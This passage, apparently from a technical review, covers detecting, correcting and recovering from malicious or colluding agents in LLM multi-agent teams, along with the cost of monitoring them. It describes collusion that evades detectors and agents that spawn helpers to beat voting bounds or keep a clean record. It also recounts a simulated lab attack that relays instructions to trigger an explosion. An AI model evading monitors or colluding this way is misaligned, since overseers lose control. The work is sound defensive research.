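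$$\text{recall} \;\le\; \alpha + \sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$$

The proof starts with the set of possible records that a detector flags. The probability that a record falls in this set can be higher under collusion than under honest work by at most the total variation distance, which is the largest such difference for any set. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to √(ε/2).

With α at 1% and ε at 0.005, recall can't exceed 6%. This is the team-level counterpart of the theorem about single messages. If colluders behave almost exactly like honest agents, no detector can catch many of them without also flagging many honest ones. However, the limit doesn't show how small ε can get before collusion stops achieving anything, and Ghanem hasn't yet measured this for real agents.

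Evidence can build up over time. If each of 100 independent decisions adds 0.005 to ε, the total is 0.5 and the limit rises from 6% to 51%. A detector that resets every session loses the evidence from earlier ones.

Repeated checks normally produce more false alarms. Rose and colleagues describe a sequential testing method that avoids this problem, although they haven't yet tried it on agents. The operator starts with the number 1 and, after each event, multiplies it by the ratio of the event's probability under collusion to its probability under honest work. In an honest team, the expected value of the running product stays at 1, so the chance that it reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the operator keeps watching.

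Suppose an honest reviewer approves 10% of flawed pieces and a colluding one approves 90%. Each time Reviewer 2 approves a flawed piece from Coder 3, the number is multiplied by 9, and each rejection divides it by 9. Three approvals in a row bring it to 729 and raise the alarm. The operator needs to know these rates and eventually find out which pieces were flawed.

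## Detection in systems of ten or more agents

Most tests of the detectors described so far used teams of three to eight agents. Detection is harder in larger teams because there are more honest agents to flag by mistake, more messages to check and more repetition of false content. A single malicious agent also accounts for a smaller share of the evidence.

### More honest agents to accuse

Suppose one member of the ten-agent software team is malicious, and a detector checks every agent once per round with a false positive rate of 5%. Over three rounds, it makes 27 checks on the nine honest agents. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false accusation is

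$$1-0.95^{27}\approx 0.75$$

In a team of 80 agents with one malicious agent, three rounds of checks include 237 checks on the 79 honest agents and produce about 12 false flags. The last column of the table gives the false positive rate per check needed to keep the chance of any false accusation at 5%.

| Agents | Checks on honest agents | Expected false flags | Chance of at least one | Rate needed per check |
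|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27 | 1.4 | 75% | 0.19% |
| 20 | 57 | 2.9 | 95% | 0.09% |
| 50 | 147 | 7.4 | over 99.9% | 0.035% |
| 80 | 237 | 11.9 | over 99.9% | 0.022% |

Correlated errors leave the expected number of false flags unchanged but concentrate them in fewer runs. If the detector responds to an agent's style and gives the same verdict on it every round, a team of ten has only nine independent chances of a false flag, one per honest agent, and the probability of at least one in a run falls from 75% to 37%. If an unusual question makes the detector wrong about the whole team at once, there is only one chance per round, and the probability falls to 14% for a team of any size. But each such error in a team of 80 flags all 79 honest agents.

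Some detectors' errors do seem to cluster like this. When Xu and colleagues ran G-Safeguard on commonsense questions, its false positive rate averaged 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.33 across runs. The largest standard deviation possible with that average is 0.40, which would require every run to flag either none or all of the honest agents. G-Safeguard must therefore have flagged few honest agents in most runs and the majority of them in a small number of runs. AcMAS averaged 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.02, so its errors did not cluster this way, although it flagged every honest agent when the team's work changed.

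An operator can allow for both team size and correlation by setting the threshold from the highest score that any agent reaches in each clean run. The 59 clean runs calculated earlier for limiting false alarms to 5% of runs are then enough for a team of any size. Recall tends to be lower in larger teams, because the highest of 80 honest scores tends to be higher than the highest of ten, which raises the threshold.

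Suppose honest scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and malicious scores follow the same curve shifted up by 3.29. A threshold that flags 5% of honest agents then catches 95% of malicious ones. Tightening the threshold to the false-positive rates in the table lowers recall per check to 65% in a team of ten and 41% in a team of 80. If the malicious agent's scores are independent from round to round, the detector would catch it at least once in three rounds in 96% of runs with ten agents and 79% of runs with 80.

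Averaging the scores over the whole team works much worse, because one malicious agent in a team of N shifts the average by only 1/N of the shift in its own score. With the same curves, the AUROC for telling a team with one malicious agent from a clean team is 0.77 for ten agents and 0.60 for 80.

The number of messages can grow faster than the number of agents. If every agent can write separately to every other, there are N(N−1) directed channels, or 90 for ten agents and 6,320 for 80. One malicious agent sends 1/N of the traffic, which is 10% in a team of ten and 1.25% in a team of 80. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of honest messages would raise about four false alarms per round in the team of ten and 312 in the team of 80. A chain or star with two-way links has only 18 channels for ten agents and 158 for 80.

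In larger teams, more honest agents repeat a false claim, which also makes its source harder to identify. In the earlier calculation for a fully connected team of ten, about eight of the nine honest agents were repeating the claim after two rounds. For a team of 80, the same equation gives 78 of 79, assuming each additional agent that repeats the claim is as persuasive in a large team as in a small one.

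### Tests with 20 to 80 agents

Researchers have tested several detectors on larger teams. Xu and colleagues tested AcMAS on teams of 8 to 80 agents. G-Safeguard, trained on teams of eight, was also tested on teams of up to 80 without retraining. Miao and colleagues tested BlindGuard on teams of 20 and 50 agents, and Zhou and colleagues tested INFA-Guard on teams of the same sizes.

Two newer detectors have also been tested at scale. *SAIGuard* (2026) estimates how a message would affect every agent before letting it through. *PropGuard* (2026) traces suspicious content from a few starting points to the agents it may have reached.

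In the table, percentages with an arrow show the attack success rate per agent after three rounds, first without the detector and then with it. A dash marks a detail not given with the published result.

| Detector | Agents | Malicious | Topology | Metric | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AcMAS | 8 to 80 | – | – | Accuracy | Above 97% throughout |
| G-Safeguard | 20 | – | – | Attack success | 25.9% → 0% |
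| G-Safeguard | 35 | – | – | Attack success | 26.7% → 3.0% |
| G-Safeguard | 50 | – | – | Attack success | 23.0% → 3.5% |
| G-Safeguard | 65 | – | – | Attack success | 50.8% → 11.5% |
| G-Safeguard | 80 | – | – | Attack success | 22.8% → 2.2% |
| BlindGuard | 20 | 3 | – | Attack success | 29.5% → 5.6% |
| BlindGuard | 50 | 3 | – | Attack success | 20.9% → 3.8% |
| INFA-Guard | 20 | – | – | Attack success | 20.9% → 9.1% |
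| INFA-Guard | 50 | – | – | Attack success | 17.3% → 9.2% |
| SAIGuard | 20, 50, 80 | – | Chain, tree, star | Attack success | Lower than with XG-Guard or no defence in every case |
| PropGuard | Several sizes | – | Random | Defence performance | Stable as the team grew |

These results are good evidence that several detectors still limit the spread of harm in teams of 20 to 80 agents. They provide much less evidence about whether the detectors accuse the right agents, because only the AcMAS row reports that.

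#### Does AcMAS's accuracy fit its error rates?

If a share π of agents is malicious, r is the recall and f the false positive rate,

$$\text{accuracy} = \pi r + (1-\pi)(1-f)$$

Accuracy is therefore a weighted average of the share of malicious agents caught and the share of honest agents not flagged, so it must lie between the two. In AcMAS's main synchronous tests, recall was 0.93 to 0.95 and the false positive rate was 0.04 to 0.06, so accuracy could not exceed 0.96 with any mix of honest and malicious agents. The scale test was presumably easier in some way, or its threshold was a better fit.

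Accuracy also overstates a detector's quality more as culprits become rarer. A detector that never flags anyone was 90% accurate in the earlier example with teams of ten, but it is 98.75% accurate with one culprit among 80. A detector with 97% accuracy makes an average of 2.4 errors per round of checks on a team of 80, enough to miss the only culprit and accuse an honest agent as well.

AcMAS probably did better than a detector that never flags anyone. Such a detector has an F1 of zero, and Xu and colleagues also report an F1 of 0.92 to 0.97 across their tests of models, team sizes and attack intensities. But to reach 0.92 with one culprit among 80 agents, even a detector with perfect recall would need a false positive rate of about 0.2% or less. The larger teams seem more likely to have contained many malicious agents, since Xu and colleagues varied the share up to 40% elsewhere. If so,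 the test shows that AcMAS can handle many agents, but not that it can find one culprit among 80.

If a team has one malicious agent, a detector with a recall of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 0.05 has an F1 of 0.83 in a team of eight, which falls to 0.32 in a team of 80.

#### Reading the attack success rates

The percentages in BlindGuard make the larger team look safer than it was. Three malicious agents make up 15% of a team of 20 and 6% of a team of 50. Without a defence, attack success after one round was 15.9% in the smaller team and 5.7% in the larger, so nearly all the harmful agents were probably the original attackers. By the third round, the rates correspond to about six harmful agents in the team of 20 and ten in the team of 50, so the attackers had apparently turned about three other agents harmful in the smaller team and seven in the larger. With BlindGuard, about one agent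 behaved harmfully in the team of 20 and about two in the team of 50.

The BlindGuard test also can't show how false alarms grow with team size, because the detector always flags three agents. *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (2026) similarly allows each detector in its comparison at most three flags per round. Its test of scalability to "larger" teams uses seven agents, three of them malicious.

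G-Safeguard's results show no steady trend with team size. The team of 65 had by far the highest attack success, but 9.6% of its agents were already behaving harmfully at the start, compared with almost none in the other teams. Something other than size probably made that test harder. In INFA-Guard's team of 50, attack success fell from 10.2% to 9.2% over three rounds, which Zhou and colleagues call "self-healing". The drop equals half an agent, so it could easily be chance.

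SAIGuard could raise more false alarms in larger teams. It learns from honest runs and blocks a message if the predicted effect on the whole team, or on any single agent, is too unusual. The threshold for a single agent is about three standard deviations above the median of honest cases. If scores followed a bell curve, an honest message would pass that threshold for a given agent 0.135% of the time. If the agents' scores were also independent, these checks would block 1.1% of honest messages in a team of eight and 10% in a team of 80. SAIGuard had 98.4% precision and 99.0% recall in an experiment that apparently used its standard team of eight, but only attack success is reported for its larger tests.

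Examining fewer agents closely is one way to limit false alarms. PropGuard gives every reply a quick risk score, starts from the riskiest, and uses a trained model to decide which connected messages to examine next and when to stop. A language model then judges only the collected material. On commonsense questions in a random topology, attack success was 45.3% without a defence and 18.3% with PropGuard. It was 33.7% when PropGuard instead worked outward through all neighbours, and 31.0% when it picked a fixed number of the riskiest items. How PropGuard chooses what to examine therefore matters, but it may never examine an attacker whose reply gets a low risk score.

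### Does one culprit do more damage in a larger team?

Xie and colleagues measured the damage from one malicious agent in decentralized teams of two to six. The agent shifted the question while the team wrote short HumanEval programs over two rounds. Accuracy was 0.56 with three agents and 0.31 with six. In a separate test with three agents, accuracy also fell as the number of rounds rose from one to four.

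The decline occurred even though the culprit's share of the team fell from a third to a sixth. A possible explanation is that every agent that accepts the altered question repeats it, so members of a larger team encounter it more often. But some of the decline may come from team size itself, since Cursor's twenty equal agents slowed to the output of two or three without any adversary. Comparing each attacked team with a clean team of the same size would separate the two effects.

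The evidence covers teams of at most six agents. Extending the trend to ten would be a mistake, because a straight line through the two published figures would put accuracy below zero.

The damage in a larger team probably depends on how the team combines its members' work. If 50 agents vote and ten are wrong, the other 40 can still produce the right answer, even though more agents were misled than in a team of 20. The software team doesn't vote on Coder 3's generator, so once Reviewer 2 approves it, another 40 honest coders elsewhere in the system would not make it safer, and some might copy it.

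### Ten copies and ten specialists

Detecting a malicious agent among ten copies of one model answering the same question is very different from detecting one among ten specialists with different tools. With copies, a larger team can make detection easier, because fifty answers to the same question give a better picture of normal work than five do, so an isolated wrong answer stands out more clearly.

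A detector that compares agents doing the same job may have no peers to compare a specialist with. To such a detector, a system of 80 agents split evenly among ten roles is more like ten teams of eight. The software team has five coders but only one tester and one planner. Adding other workers gives the planner no peers, so a detector would have to compare it with its own past work or with planners from other runs.

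The clearest published test with specialists used only five agents. Xu and colleagues' HotPotQA team had one agent each to identify the people and things in a question, retrieve documents, select evidence, reason through the intermediate steps and write the answer. AcMAS did well with this team, but the result doesn't show how it would do with ten different jobs and sets of tools.

Agreement among copies is also weaker evidence than it looks. Yang and colleagues point out that a shared model, prompt or source can make agents behave alike even if nobody coordinates them. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, then for estimating an average, N agents are worth only

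$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ρ at 0.1, ten agents are worth 5.3 and 80 are worth 9.0. With ρ at 0.5, both teams are worth about two. A detector that treats agreement among 80 copies as 80 separate confirmations will therefore be far too confident that the one dissenting agent is the culprit.

False accusations are harder to notice in a team of identical agents because the others can do the accused agent's work. In the software team, by contrast, a false flag on the only tester would stop the work. Miao and colleagues ran BlindGuard on two sets of questions without any attack, so all of its flags must have been false. Accuracy was between 88% and 90% on one set, compared with 90% without BlindGuard, and stayed at 100% on the other.

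### Teams that gain members as they run

The results above come from teams of different sizes, not from teams that grew during a run. G-Safeguard's network can process a graph of any size, and AcMAS can score a new agent as soon as it replies, but neither ability shows what happens when agents join faster than an operator can establish who they are.

Yang and colleagues note that when agents can create other agents, a guarantee stated as a malicious share depends on who counts as a member. One such guarantee, from classical work on fault tolerance, covers voting protocols in which fewer than a third of the members lie. One malicious agent in a team of ten is well within that limit. If it could add four helpers that it controlled, it and its helpers would make up 5 of 14 members, and the guarantee would no longer apply. With nine helpers, they would make up 10 of 19, and a detector that looks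 for outliers could start flagging the honest minority.

Growth during a run can also lower the share of agents that are malicious. If an honest planner adds 40 honest workers to the team of ten, that share falls from 10% to 2%, and the precision of the earlier example detector falls from 0.68 to 0.28.

New members also lack a history. A-Trust evaluates an agent on its last 20 tasks, and AgentXposed needs early messages for a baseline, but a helper created for one job may finish before either method has enough data. If new agents start with a clean record, a malicious agent can keep its own record clean by passing its work to helpers. If they inherit their creator's record, a false accusation against the planner would cast suspicion on every worker it created. The operator at least needs to log which agent created which, so that if Coder 3 is later flagged, the operator can trace the agents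 it created.

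## Removing, correcting or discounting a suspected agent

Once an agent is flagged, the operator can remove it, try to correct it, or keep it on the team and give its messages less weight. Removing it loses whatever it would have contributed, and a corrected agent may still serve the adversary. Giving suspicious messages less weight doesn't require identifying the malicious agent, but it can also lead the team to ignore honest agents that report something unusual.

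### Cutting off the suspect

G-Safeguard and BlindGuard both block messages from agents they flag. Xu and colleagues compared blocking with AcMAS's built-in correction method, using the same five attacks as in their detection tests. In the table, a team counts as finishing a task if it produces a final answer, right or wrong. The last three columns give the percentage of correct answers.

| Condition | Tasks finished | Attack success | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K | HotPotQA |
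|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | – | 98.9 | 82.8 | 62.1 |
| Attack, no defence | – | 88% | 16.1 | 9.0 | 4.4 |
| G-Safeguard (removal) | 83% | 13% | 78.9 | 63.9 | 35.5 |
| BlindGuard (removal) | 78% | 22% | 73.5 | 58.1 | 33.2 |
| AcMAS (correction) | 98% | 3% | 98.6 | 81.3 | 61.9 |

Removal did worst on HotPotQA, where five specialists depended on one another's work. Teams finished 68% of these tasks with G-Safeguard and 66% with BlindGuard, compared with 96% with AcMAS's correction. Xu and colleagues describe the difference as a fall, but they give no completion rate for a team without an attack.

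Some of the lost accuracy comes from attacks that the detectors failed to stop. If removal did not lower accuracy and each successful attack made one answer wrong, teams with G-Safeguard would have answered about 80% of CommonsenseQA questions and 53% of HotPotQA questions correctly. They scored 79% and 36%. Removal therefore seems to lower accuracy only slightly when agents can stand in for one another, and much more when each has its own job.

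Another test on HotPotQA kept AcMAS's detector and changed only the response to suspected agents. Teams finished 98% of tasks with correction and 68% with removal, and attacks succeeded in 5% and 15% of cases respectively. The removal figures are identical to G-Safeguard's, although G-Safeguard wrongly flagged 25% of honest agents on this task and AcMAS only 5%. Unless the match is a coincidence, most of the drop in completed tasks came from removing compromised agents, not honest ones. An operator could avoid much of that drop by replacing the suspect with a clean copy of the model, but Xu and colleagues didn't test this.

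### Steering activations back to normal

AcMAS corrects a flagged agent by having it write its reply again while shifting its final-layer activation towards the prototype of honest work:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \lambda(\mu - h), \qquad \lambda = \min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{\delta - 0.12}{0.35 - 0.12}\right)\right)$$

h is the agent's activation, μ is the prototype and δ is the distance between them. The strength λ is 0 when δ is at the detection threshold of 0.12 and reaches 1 when δ is 0.35. About 95% of malicious replies in the calibration data had a δ below 0.35.

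In the earlier two-dimensional example, Coder 3 had a distance of 0.155, so λ is about 0.15. Its activation, divided by its length, moves from (0.98, 0.22) to (0.93, 0.29), and the distance falls to 0.114, just below the threshold. The published formula doesn't divide h by its length, although Xu and colleagues did divide the activations they averaged to get the prototype by their lengths. Without the division, the distance would fall only to 0.143, and AcMAS would still flag Coder 3.

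At a distance of 0.35 or more, the prototype replaces the agent's activation completely. The model chooses its next word from the final layer, so replacing the activation at every word would remove everything specific to the task from the reply. Replacement probably rarely did much damage in the tests, since even with three quarters of the agents compromised, teams finished 82% of tasks with steering, compared with 52% with removal.

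Steering leaves the cause of the error in place. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, a team has to name the country where the author of *The Lord of the Rings* was born. One agent identifies Tolkien, a second looks up his birthplace and a third names the country. A false entry in the second agent's memory gives the birthplace as England. Removing this agent leaves the third without a birthplace, whereas steering it leads the team to the right answer, South Africa. The example doesn't show where the steered agent finds the correct birthplace, since the false entry is still in its memory. The birthplace may come from the model's training data, which wouldn't help with a fact recorded only in a company's own files.

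A planted agent likewise keeps its hostile instructions, so AcMAS has to catch and correct it every time it replies harmfully.

### Talking an agent back to its role

Xie and colleagues tested a correction method that needs only text. The system poses as the client and sends the suspected agent several messages reminding it of its role and the team's task. On five datasets, they compared this with removing the agent. The malicious agent always argued for an inferior option, which was the easiest to detect of the four covert behaviours they studied.

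Removal raised accuracy by around 10 points in several of the tests on knowledge and arithmetic. This behaviour had lowered decentralized teams' accuracy on MMLU by 12 points, so a gain of that size would undo most of the damage. Reminders generally helped less. On HumanEval, however, removing the malicious member lowered accuracy in all three team structures, while reminders raised it by 2 to 4 points. Xie and colleagues suggest that programming benefits from having more agents, and that a reminded agent can still contribute.

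With 100 programs per structure, a gain of 2 to 4 points could be chance, although all three structures showed a gain. Any benefit from reminders is still somewhat surprising, since the malicious agents had covert instructions to mislead the team. An agent trained by an adversary might respond less, or might agree with the reminder and resume its sabotage later.

### Voting without naming a culprit

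An operator who doesn't know which agent is malicious can combine the agents' answers so that a few bad agents can't decide the result. Computer scientists call a member of a group Byzantine if it may behave arbitrarily, for example by sending conflicting messages to other members. Classical fault-tolerant protocols let the honest members agree as long as fewer than a third of all members are Byzantine.

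A simple argument shows where this bound comes from. Suppose f of n members are faulty. An honest member can't wait for more than n − f replies, because the faulty members may never answer. But the missing replies might belong to slow honest members, in which case f of the replies it has received are from faulty ones. The honest replies outnumber them only if

$$(n-f)-f > f, \quad \text{or} \quad n > 3f$$

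A team of ten can therefore tolerate three faulty members and a team of seven only two. If a trusted coordinator collected every vote, an honest majority would be enough.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, report that teams of language models often exceed the classical bound, coping with six malicious members out of seven. But the "malicious" agents were weaker models, given ten questions per task that such models tend to get wrong. On the mathematics questions, 63% to 71% of the agents' first answers were correct. If six of the seven agents had always answered wrongly, at most 14% would have been correct.

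One voting method gives more weight to confident agents, which an adversary can exploit by faking confidence. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested this method on teams of four strong honest agents, two weak honest ones and one adversary that always reported full confidence. In fully connected teams answering commonsense questions, the share of agents with the right answer fell from 69% to 14%.

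Lee and colleagues propose a method in which agents ignore one another's stated confidence. The operator first chooses F, the number of faulty colleagues to allow for. In each round, every agent then does the following:

1. It scores its own answer and each colleague's answer for correctness, from 0 to 1.
2. It ignores up to F of the lowest-scoring colleagues, but only if their answers score below its own.
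3. It revises its answer using the remaining ones, or keeps its own if none is better.

In the same test, the share of correct answers stayed at 69.5%. The test had only 30 commonsense questions, but the result was similar on 100 mathematics problems. Unlike SentinelNet's blacklist, the filter also starts afresh each round, so one bad answer doesn't exclude an agent for the rest of the debate.

Lee and colleagues prove that, for a reliable agent, every answer that survives the filter scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable teammate. But the agent assigns these scores itself, so a false answer that looks convincing can still pass. The proof also requires a well-connected team. A fully connected team of ten can tolerate four faulty members, but the software team has too few links to tolerate even one. Its members also do different jobs, so they have no common answer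 to vote on.

Language models fit the classical theory badly in other ways. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that their outputs vary at random, that their misbehaviour can develop gradually, and that the number of compromised agents in a team can change during a run.

### When honest agents make the same mistake

Agreement among honest agents helps only if most of them are right, and agents that share a model or a source often make the same mistakes. Adding copies of a model to a vote doesn't correct its systematic errors. According to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), as copies are added, the vote's accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right.

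Mixing different models doesn't guarantee independent errors either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models making rough numerical estimates tended to err in the same direction on the same questions. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than the rest.

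Better models may make this worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to have given the same answer if they were more accurate models. Two models with no publicly known connection gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

### Making every agent more suspicious

Another way to avoid naming a culprit is to make all the agents warier of what they read. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, using a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents, including a manager and a robot engineer. Early in each run, one of the other five received a harmful instruction. Other agents might then get an urgent message asking them to drop their work and help with a supposedly necessary procedure. The attack succeeded if an agent ran code that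 would make the robot cause an explosion.

The harmful request often passed through several agents before reaching one that could carry it out. Agents mostly rephrased the request as they passed it on, so a filter that looks for known wording would probably miss many of the later messages.

Peigné and colleagues tried two kinds of defence, each in a passive and an active version. One gave agents an added safety instruction to beware of suspicious messages. The other, which the paper calls a vaccine, gave them a false memory of safely handling a malicious message in an unrelated situation. The active versions also encouraged agents to stop such messages from spreading, for example by warning other agents.

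To measure cooperation, the researchers separately gave agents harmless but unusual instructions and counted how often they complied. The table averages the results over five OpenAI models, with 36 laboratory runs per model and defence.

| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% |
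| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Safety instructions made the agents much less cooperative. With the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, these instructions prevented every explosion, but the passive one cut compliance with harmless instructions from 92% to 26%, and the active one cut it to 17%. Vaccines caused no loss of cooperation on average, and the active vaccine also prevented the most explosions. The "tax" in the paper's title therefore depends on the defence and can be avoided.

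No defence worked equally well for every model. The passive vaccine left GPT-4o mini no safer, at 50%, and instructions seemed to make GPT-3.5 Turbo less safe. These are all 2024 models, and the experiment covers one laboratory and one kind of harm. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that following odd instructions is only a rough measure of collaboration. It still captures a real drawback, because an overly wary coder might ignore Reviewer 2's unusual but honest warning about the reset codes.

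### Undoing what the agent left behind

Stopping a malicious agent doesn't undo what it has already done, or as Yang and colleagues put it, "containment is not recovery". If the operator removes Coder 3, its weak generator is still in the shared files and in Coder 1's feature, and customers still have the reset codes in their inboxes.

Yang and colleagues list the main parts of a recovery: finding everything derived from the compromise, withdrawing inherited authority, repairing what remains and checking that the system is secure again. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, adds that operators should isolate suspicious material and record where it came from before deleting anything, so that the repair doesn't destroy the evidence. In the software team, this could mean the following:

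1. Isolate the generator and save the logs.
2. Trace every copy of the code and every memory, summary and saved plan that relies on it.
3. Withdraw Coder 3's permissions and those of any agents it created.
4. Replace the generator and redo the work that depended on it.
5. Test the new codes and cancel the old ones.

Restoring a backup can save some of this work, but only if the malicious agent couldn't alter the backup. In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026), protected backups restored the agent's files after all eight attacks tested, but an attack could also destroy backups within the agent's reach. Each successful restoration also erased the one legitimate update the researchers had made since the backup.

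*Safe to Resume?* (2026) warns that a partial restoration may bring back unsafe files while keeping the record that they passed a later check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that an agent restored to an earlier point can also conflict with agents that have continued working. Restoration can't undo effects outside the system, such as the emails to customers. The operator has to compensate for those, in this case by cancelling the codes.

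*PropGuard* automates part of the repair. It traces how harmful content spread, then looks for the earliest harmful step. Depending on the cause, it corrects that step by suppressing an instruction, cleaning a memory, rerunning a tool or rewriting a reply. The affected agents then redo the later steps in order. In teams arranged as chains and trees, attacks succeeded 6% to 18% of the time with PropGuard and 11% to 27% with G-Safeguard, and PropGuard had the lower rate in all ten comparisons. The two systems also detect attacks differently, so the repair may not account for the whole gap.

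Few other defences attempt recovery. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, classified 2 of 452 safeguards as recovery and 14 as correction. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found no work that reported how often recovery succeeds, how much information it loses or how much time and computing power it takes.

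## What monitoring costs in speed and how much of it to do

An operator can avoid much of this repair work by catching a malicious agent before others use its output, but every check raises latency (the time one task takes from start to finish), lowers throughput (the number of tasks the team finishes per minute), uses tokens, or occupies hardware that could otherwise run agents. These effects don't always occur together. Some checks double latency but leave throughput unchanged, while others add no delay but double the hardware bill.

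### Latency and throughput in a chain

Suppose ten agents work in a chain, each on its own machine. If stage i takes sᵢ seconds,

$$\text{latency} = \sum_i s_i, \qquad \text{throughput} = \frac{1}{\max_i s_i}$$

If each stage takes 1.5 seconds, a task takes 15 seconds. But each agent can start on the next task as soon as it hands over the previous one, so the chain finishes a task every 1.5 seconds, or 40 a minute.

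A team could add a judge, a language model that takes 1.5 seconds to read each message. How much this slows the team depends on where the judge runs and whether the recipient has to wait for it.

| Arrangement | Latency | Tasks per minute | Machines | Tasks per machine per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 15 s | 40 | 10 | 4 |
| Inline judge on the agents' own machines | 30 s | 20 | 10 | 2 |
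| Inline judge on separate machines | 30 s | 40 | 20 | 2 |
| Judge on separate machines, nobody waits | 15 s | 40 | 20 | 2 |

When an inline judge runs on separate machines, the agent can begin its next task while the judge reads. Throughput stays at 40 because the operator pays for ten more machines. If nobody waits for the judge, latency stays the same too, but the recipient may act on a bad message before the verdict arrives.

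When some stages take longer than others, some checks don't reduce throughput. If the last agent is a tester that needs 6 seconds, the chain finishes 10 tasks a minute. Running the judge on the other nine agents' machines raises latency from 19.5 to 33 seconds but leaves throughput at 10, because those agents were already waiting for the tester. Running it on the tester's machine cuts throughput to 8 tasks a minute.

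This free capacity disappears if the agents share a pool of machines that is always busy. Throughput then depends on the total computation per task, so a monitor that adds 20% to the computation lowers throughput by 17% (1 − 1/1.2), whichever agent it checks.

### Measured costs

Xu and colleagues timed AcMAS, their activation-based detector, on a single A100 data-centre graphics processor. Copying out the activation took 2.3 milliseconds and computing its distance from the prototype took less than 1 millisecond. Together, these steps took 0.22% of the time the model needed to reply. A reply therefore took about 1.5 seconds, the same as in the chain above. In that chain, AcMAS would raise latency from 15 to 15.03 seconds and lower throughput from 40 to 39.9 tasks a minute.

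Correcting a flagged agent took 185.3 milliseconds, or 12.4% of the reply time. That is surprisingly short, since correction generates the reply again and should take about as long as the original reply. Even if it took that long and AcMAS wrongly flagged 5% of honest replies, the chain would still finish 38 tasks a minute.

Monitoring large and varied workloads costs more. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that the system OpenAI introduced in August for its riskiest work adds about 20% to the computing cost of that work. OpenAI said it would not pass this cost on to customers. The figure covers only computation, not how long agents wait.

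For a judge that reads text, the main cost is tokens. Pramod and colleagues give the cost of monitoring one run as

$$\text{cost} = \kappa_{\text{in}}\sum_{t}\ell(V_t) + \kappa_{\text{out}}\,N_s\sum_{t}\ell(o_t)$$

The sums cover every moment t at which the judge gives a score. V is the text it reads, o is the text it writes, and ℓ is the length of a text in tokens. The two κ are the prices of reading and writing a token, and N is the number of ratings the judge averages for each score.

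The number of tokens a judge reads depends mainly on how much of the conversation it sees each time. Suppose ten agents each send one 200-token message per round for five rounds. A judge reads 10,000 tokens if it reads each message once, but 255,000 if it rereads the whole conversation at every message. With 20 agents, those totals rise to 20,000 and 1,010,000, so doubling the team doubles the reading under the first method and roughly quadruples it under the second. Rereading everything only at the end of each round would take 30,000 tokens for the team of ten, but the judge might then notice a bad message a full round late.

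The additional reading improves detection. In Pramod and colleagues' tests on single agents, a Gemma 4 monitor that was given only the current message caught 78% of attacks that split up a harmful goal and 82% of hijackings by a tool result, while flagging at most 10% of harmless transcripts. When it was given the whole conversation, it caught 94% of the split-up attacks and over 99% of the hijackings.

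Longer written reasoning helped less, and it can make a judge's output ten to a hundred times as long. Asking one monitor to reason step by step raised its catch rate for split-up attacks only from 94.4% to 94.9%, although more of its flags came at the right moment.

Running the monitor on a smaller model also saves money, but it can make detection worse. Monitors with 2 billion parameters kept an AUROC of at least 0.90 on the main set of split-up attacks. For hijackings, the AUROC of the better design fell from 0.98 with 27 billion parameters to 0.81 with 2 billion.

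The other methods differ in what they add to a team's work:

- Graph detectors such as G-Safeguard run a small embedding model and a small network, which should take little computation compared with the agents themselves. But they score a whole round at once, so an agent that has finished early has to wait for the slowest.
- Mutual review, as in PeerGuard, has every agent read every other agent's reasoning. That is 90 readings per round in a team of ten and 380 in a team of 20.
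- Questioning, as in AgentXposed, needs a judge to keep every agent's profile up to date, and then takes up the suspect's time as well. If every reply and every judgment takes 1.5 seconds, three questions hold up the suspect for 9 seconds, or six ordinary tasks.

### Checking a sample of the messages

An operator who can't afford to check every message can check a random share q of them. Suppose the judge runs on the agents' own machines, recognizes 70% of the bad messages it reads, and makes independent errors. If the malicious agent sends five bad messages, the judge flags at least one with probability

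$$1-(1-0.7q)^5$$

The average stage takes 1.5(1 + q) seconds, so the chain finishes 40/(1 + q) tasks a minute.

| Share checked | Catches at least one of five | Catches the first one | Tasks per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 40 |
| 20% | 53% | 14% | 33 |
| 50% | 88% | 35% | 27 |
| 100% | 99.8% | 70% | 20 |

Throughput is about 6.7 tasks a minute lower in each row than in the row above it. Detection rises by 53 percentage points with the first step down, 35 with the next and only 11 with the last. Sampling looks much less attractive if the first bad message is enough to do the harm, because a 20% sample catches that message only 14% of the time.

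The throughput figures assume that messages can queue between stages. In a synchronous team, all ten agents hand over their work at the same moment, so one check delays everyone. With a 20% sample, at least one of the ten messages needs a check in 89% of rounds (1 − 0.8¹⁰), and throughput falls to 21 tasks a minute. The operator would lose nearly as much throughput as by checking everything, but get only about half the detection. It makes more sense in such a team to check all the messages in some randomly chosen rounds and none in the others.

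False alarms add to the cost. If the judge wrongly flags a share f of the honest messages it reads, and clearing each one holds up the stage for v seconds, the chain finishes

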